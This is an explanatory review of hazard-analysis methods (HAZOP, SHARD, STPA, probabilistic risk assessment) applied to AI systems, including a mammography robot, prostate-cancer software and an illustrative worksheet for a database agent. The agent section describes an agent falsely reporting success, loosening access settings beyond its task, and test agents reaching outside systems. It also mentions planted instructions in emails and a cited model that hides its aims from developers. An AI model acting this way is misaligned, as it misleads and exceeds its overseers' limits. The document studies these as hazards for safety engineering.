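ISO's companion working draft *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO/WD 25366) describes how to verify automated controls with techniques from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It refers to systems developed under ISO 6135 and could also apply to other off-road machinery.

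Both methods should transfer well to earth-moving machines, because these have a clear intended function and can easily injure someone. The operational domain is harder to define. Fraunhofer IESE's *pioneering situation aware autonomy and safety* describes the variability of off-road environments as unique to that field. A road-vehicle team can list lane widths and speed limits, but an excavator creates new slopes and piles of soil as it works. A fence around the site makes the domain smaller by keeping out most traffic, but the ground inside still changes shape. Makers of machines without a SOTIF standard will have to rely on more general documents, such as the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440.

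### A robot that supports patients

Guide words have proved useful for a machine that touches people. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with a weak upper body in position for a breast X-ray, because radiation prevents staff from doing so. Thermal sensors estimate the patient's posture, and force sensors help the arms support her without pressing too hard.

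The team used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a variant of HAZOP that follows the flow of information through a computer system. SHARD has only five guide words, which the team redefined for robots:

| Guide word | Meaning for a robot |
|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not provide a service when it should |
| Commission | It acts without a valid trigger |
| Early | It acts before a condition is met, or interrupts the user |
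| Late | It responds too slowly |
| Value | It uses wrong data or, for example, too much force |

Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives first agreed on the steps of the MammoBot examination, which gave the analysts a stated intent for each step. The team also used STPA to find hazards that arise from the way people operate the robot. Many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or a misunderstanding of what the robot was doing, and could occur without any part failing. The resulting requirements make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment. MammoBot's design already requires checks on the patient's posture and the system's readiness, as well as the radiographer's approval, before the arms move or the X-ray starts.

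A screening room with a fixed procedure is about as favourable a setting for hazard analysis as SMIRK's empty road. Stefanakos and colleagues also point out that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design the team examined. Retraining a learned component can make the system differ in this way even if the design drawings stay the same.

### A SHARD study of prostate cancer software

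SHARD has also been useful for software that injures nobody directly. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) studied the Paige Prostate Suite at one of three British hospital trusts that were trying it out. A laboratory scans slides of biopsy tissue, and a neural network classifies each slide as suspicious or not. On suspicious slides, it also marks the most suspicious point and maps the suspicious areas. A second network then estimates the Gleason score, which describes how aggressive the cancer looks. A pathologist, who can view all of this output, makes the diagnosis.

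A team with clinical, machine-learning and safety expertise applied SHARD to this workflow and found eight hazards. It rated probability on a three-level scale and severity on a four-level scale:

| Guide word | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The software does not flag a slide with cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Commission | It flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
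| Incorrect | It flags a slide with cancer but marks a benign point | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Incorrect | The map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | The map includes benign tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Incorrect | The map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
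| Late | The result is delayed | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The guide word "early" produced no hazard. The wording of the Gleason row shows how hard it can be to state an intent for a medical system. Expert pathologists often disagree about the score, so Jia and colleagues call the software's answer "discrepant" rather than "wrong". The answer deviates from one doctor's opinion, which may itself be mistaken.

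The team then applied SHARD to the technical workflow to look for causes. For five of the eight hazards, the only cause it listed was that the model had produced the wrong output, which is no more informative than "misclassification" in the SMIRK worksheet. Jia and colleagues mention more specific conditions elsewhere, such as out-of-focus slides or tissue samples that lie too close together. Under ISO 21448, these would be possible triggering conditions, and a laboratory can check for them.

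The analysis was more successful with the hospital's computer systems. The hospital did not want the software to have access to patients' identities, so its systems remove them before sending the images and match the results to the patients afterwards. A mistake in the matching could attach one man's result to another man's record. To prevent this, pathologists open the results through a link unique to each patient. The software's developers could hardly have anticipated the problem, because it arose from one hospital's requirement.

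Jia and colleagues also compared their list with the developer's own, much longer hazard log. Four of the eight hazards were more precise versions of a general entry about wrong grading or measurement. Four of the eight also occurred in the hospital, in three patients' cases that the study describes. In one, the software flagged a benign slide, but the patient did have cancer in another sample. These cases show that the hazards are real, but not how often they occur or how many others the team missed.

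The risk ratings are the weakest part of the analysis. The team based the probabilities on its experience with the software, not on a count of errors. It gave a map that includes some benign tissue the same overall rating as a missed cancer. It also rated a delayed result as negligible because pathologists can work without the software, even though the ratings are meant to describe the risk before a clinician intervenes.

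There are more steps between the software's output and harm than in a car. A patient has several samples, so one missed slide need not lead to a missed diagnosis. However, slides cut from the same sample look very similar, and a network that misses a small tumour on one may well miss it on the next. The doctor is a safeguard but can also be misled by the software. In an earlier study, the software correctly classified a slide as cancerous but marked a benign point on it, and a pathologist then changed a correct diagnosis to "benign". The map, added later, makes this less likely by showing all the suspicious areas.

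Other clinical studies have started from harm to the patient or from the doctor's behaviour. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards for a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, which uses STPA, includes doctors who trust the software too much and doctors who are reluctant to use it. A team that applied guide words only to the software's output could overlook both problems, because either can happen when the output is correct.

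### An illustrative HAZOP of an agent that uses tools

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it take actions through tools, such as a web browser or a company's database. Chatbots that talk to patients fall between narrow clinical software and such agents. In a University of York thesis on conversational agents in healthcare, Aftab reports that a structured hazard analysis helped identify failures that depend on context. The evidence comes from case studies, measurements of model performance and interviews with stakeholders.

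For a general agent, the design intent might be "carries out the task it was given". Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database and email a summary to the sales team. The following worksheet is an illustration and not the record of a real study:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent reports success but has deleted nothing | Staff contact customers twice | Count the entries before and after |
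| As well as | It removes the duplicates and also loosens the database's access settings | Outsiders can read customers' data | Give the agent no right to change settings |
| Other than | It deletes the newer entry of each pair | Goods go to old addresses | Keep a backup, and have someone check a sample |
| More | It also deletes different customers who share a name | The company loses real customers' records | Stop after a set number of deletions |

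The guide words quickly produce plausible deviations. In 2026, agents under test reached computer systems outside their tests, which is an "as well as" deviation.

The worksheet has no columns for cause or likelihood because the team would have to leave most of the entries blank. An expired password might explain the "no" row, but for the other rows, "the model misunderstood the task" only restates the deviation. SMIRK's developers could at least check their training images, but a company that pays to use someone else's language model usually can't inspect its training data.

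How likely a general agent is to make an error depends on its mix of tasks, just as a detector's error rate depends on the mix of conditions. Nobody can list every context the agent will face, because its users choose the tasks. Even 299 runs without an error would support an error rate below 1% only for tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. They would provide little evidence about how the agent would handle a later request to merge two companies' databases.

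The risk of harm also grows with the length of the task. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A real agent's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since one wrong assumption at the start can affect every later step.

The intent can also be unclear. Suppose the agent emails customers to ask which of two addresses is correct. Some users would welcome this while others would strongly object, and an analyst can't tell from the original request whether it is a deviation. The agent may also treat a sentence in a customer's email as an instruction. If somebody put the sentence there to manipulate the agent, it counts as an attack, which ISO 21448 excludes.

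Chambers (2025) proposes additional guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", in a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that does not necessarily reflect its policy. "Drift" would be useful here because it prompts the team to consider what happens if the supplier updates the model. "Misinterpretation" is closer to a cause, but the team still can't tell from it which requests the model will misinterpret.

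A team can make more progress by treating each tool call, rather than the whole task, as a node. For "delete entry", the intent could be that an identical entry remains in the database. Conventional software can check this before each deletion, whatever led the model to request it. The messages between SMIRK's components offered the same advantage. These checks don't cover harm from a series of calls that are each permitted, such as reading the customer list and then pasting it into a form on a public website.

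### The case for conventional safety engineering

Researchers disagree about how much of this kind of analysis can transfer to general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to base safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) on conventional safety engineering. AI researchers have justified using safety cases by pointing to industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that those industries' record is relevant only if the methods behind it transfer too.

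Feakins and colleagues think most of those methods are missing from existing safety cases for frontier AI, which mainly argue, at the time of release, that a finished model has shown no dangerous behaviour in tests. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues propose that AI developers identify hazards early, record them in a log, reduce the risks and continue this work until the system goes out of use.

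Feakins and colleagues also object to the way some AI researchers define hazards. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes that threshold. A HAZOP team would avoid the problem by recording the source of harm first and rating its severity later.

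Feakins and colleagues offer as evidence a critique of published work and an example of a safety argument. The example covers two hazardous events: a model that hides its real aims from its developers, and a model that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both come from earlier AI safety research, so the example doesn't show that conventional hazard identification would have found them. Feakins and colleagues also accept that many quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI. The prostate study, which Habli also co-wrote, is better evidence that conventional methods can help with learned systems, although it concerns software with one narrow task.

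### The case for adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents by tracing the sequences of events that lead to them. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) consider the method promising but argue that it needs substantial changes before it is applied to AI. In a power grid, assessors can diagram the generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. A neural network has no such parts, which is also why the HAZOP team got stuck when it made SMIRK's detector a node. A general-purpose system can also fail in ways that no assessor has diagrammed, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not expect.

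In the framework proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors go through the aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on. They trace paths from these aspects to harm in society and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. They must also record their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues support the proposal by comparing AI with older technologies, and they provide a workbook for the assessment.

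The bands would fill the missing likelihood column in the agent worksheet, but where data are scarce, the numbers would come largely from judgement. Two competent teams could easily disagree about them, as the two British defence contractors did about severity. If the teams wrote down their assumptions, it would at least be easier to find out why.

### The case for strategies without probabilities

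Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that probabilities are the right place to start. The usual formula for total risk is

R = Σ fᵢ · cᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often event i happens in a year and cᵢ is the damage it does each time. The sum leaves out every event that nobody has listed, and for a new language-model system both the list and the frequencies are poor. They therefore recommend choosing from more than 100 strategies from other fields that work without such numbers. HAZOP is one of them. Others include several different filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and a safe state in which a person takes over.

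Gutfraind and Bier's evidence comes from one earlier project, a system that answered questions using a knowledge base and sometimes made things up. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests that the catalogue can give developers new ideas, but the ratings don't show whether those ideas reduce false answers. The project also didn't examine deliberate attacks, although Gutfraind and Bier recommend many of the strategies for countering them.

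This approach is the most practical starting point for the database agent. A cap on deletions limits the damage whether the model misread the request or followed a planted instruction, and the company can set it today. Gutfraind and Bier expect developers to rely more on probabilities once they have data. A developer that sells one model to thousands of companies has a harder problem, because each customer decides which tools to connect and how much the model may do with them.
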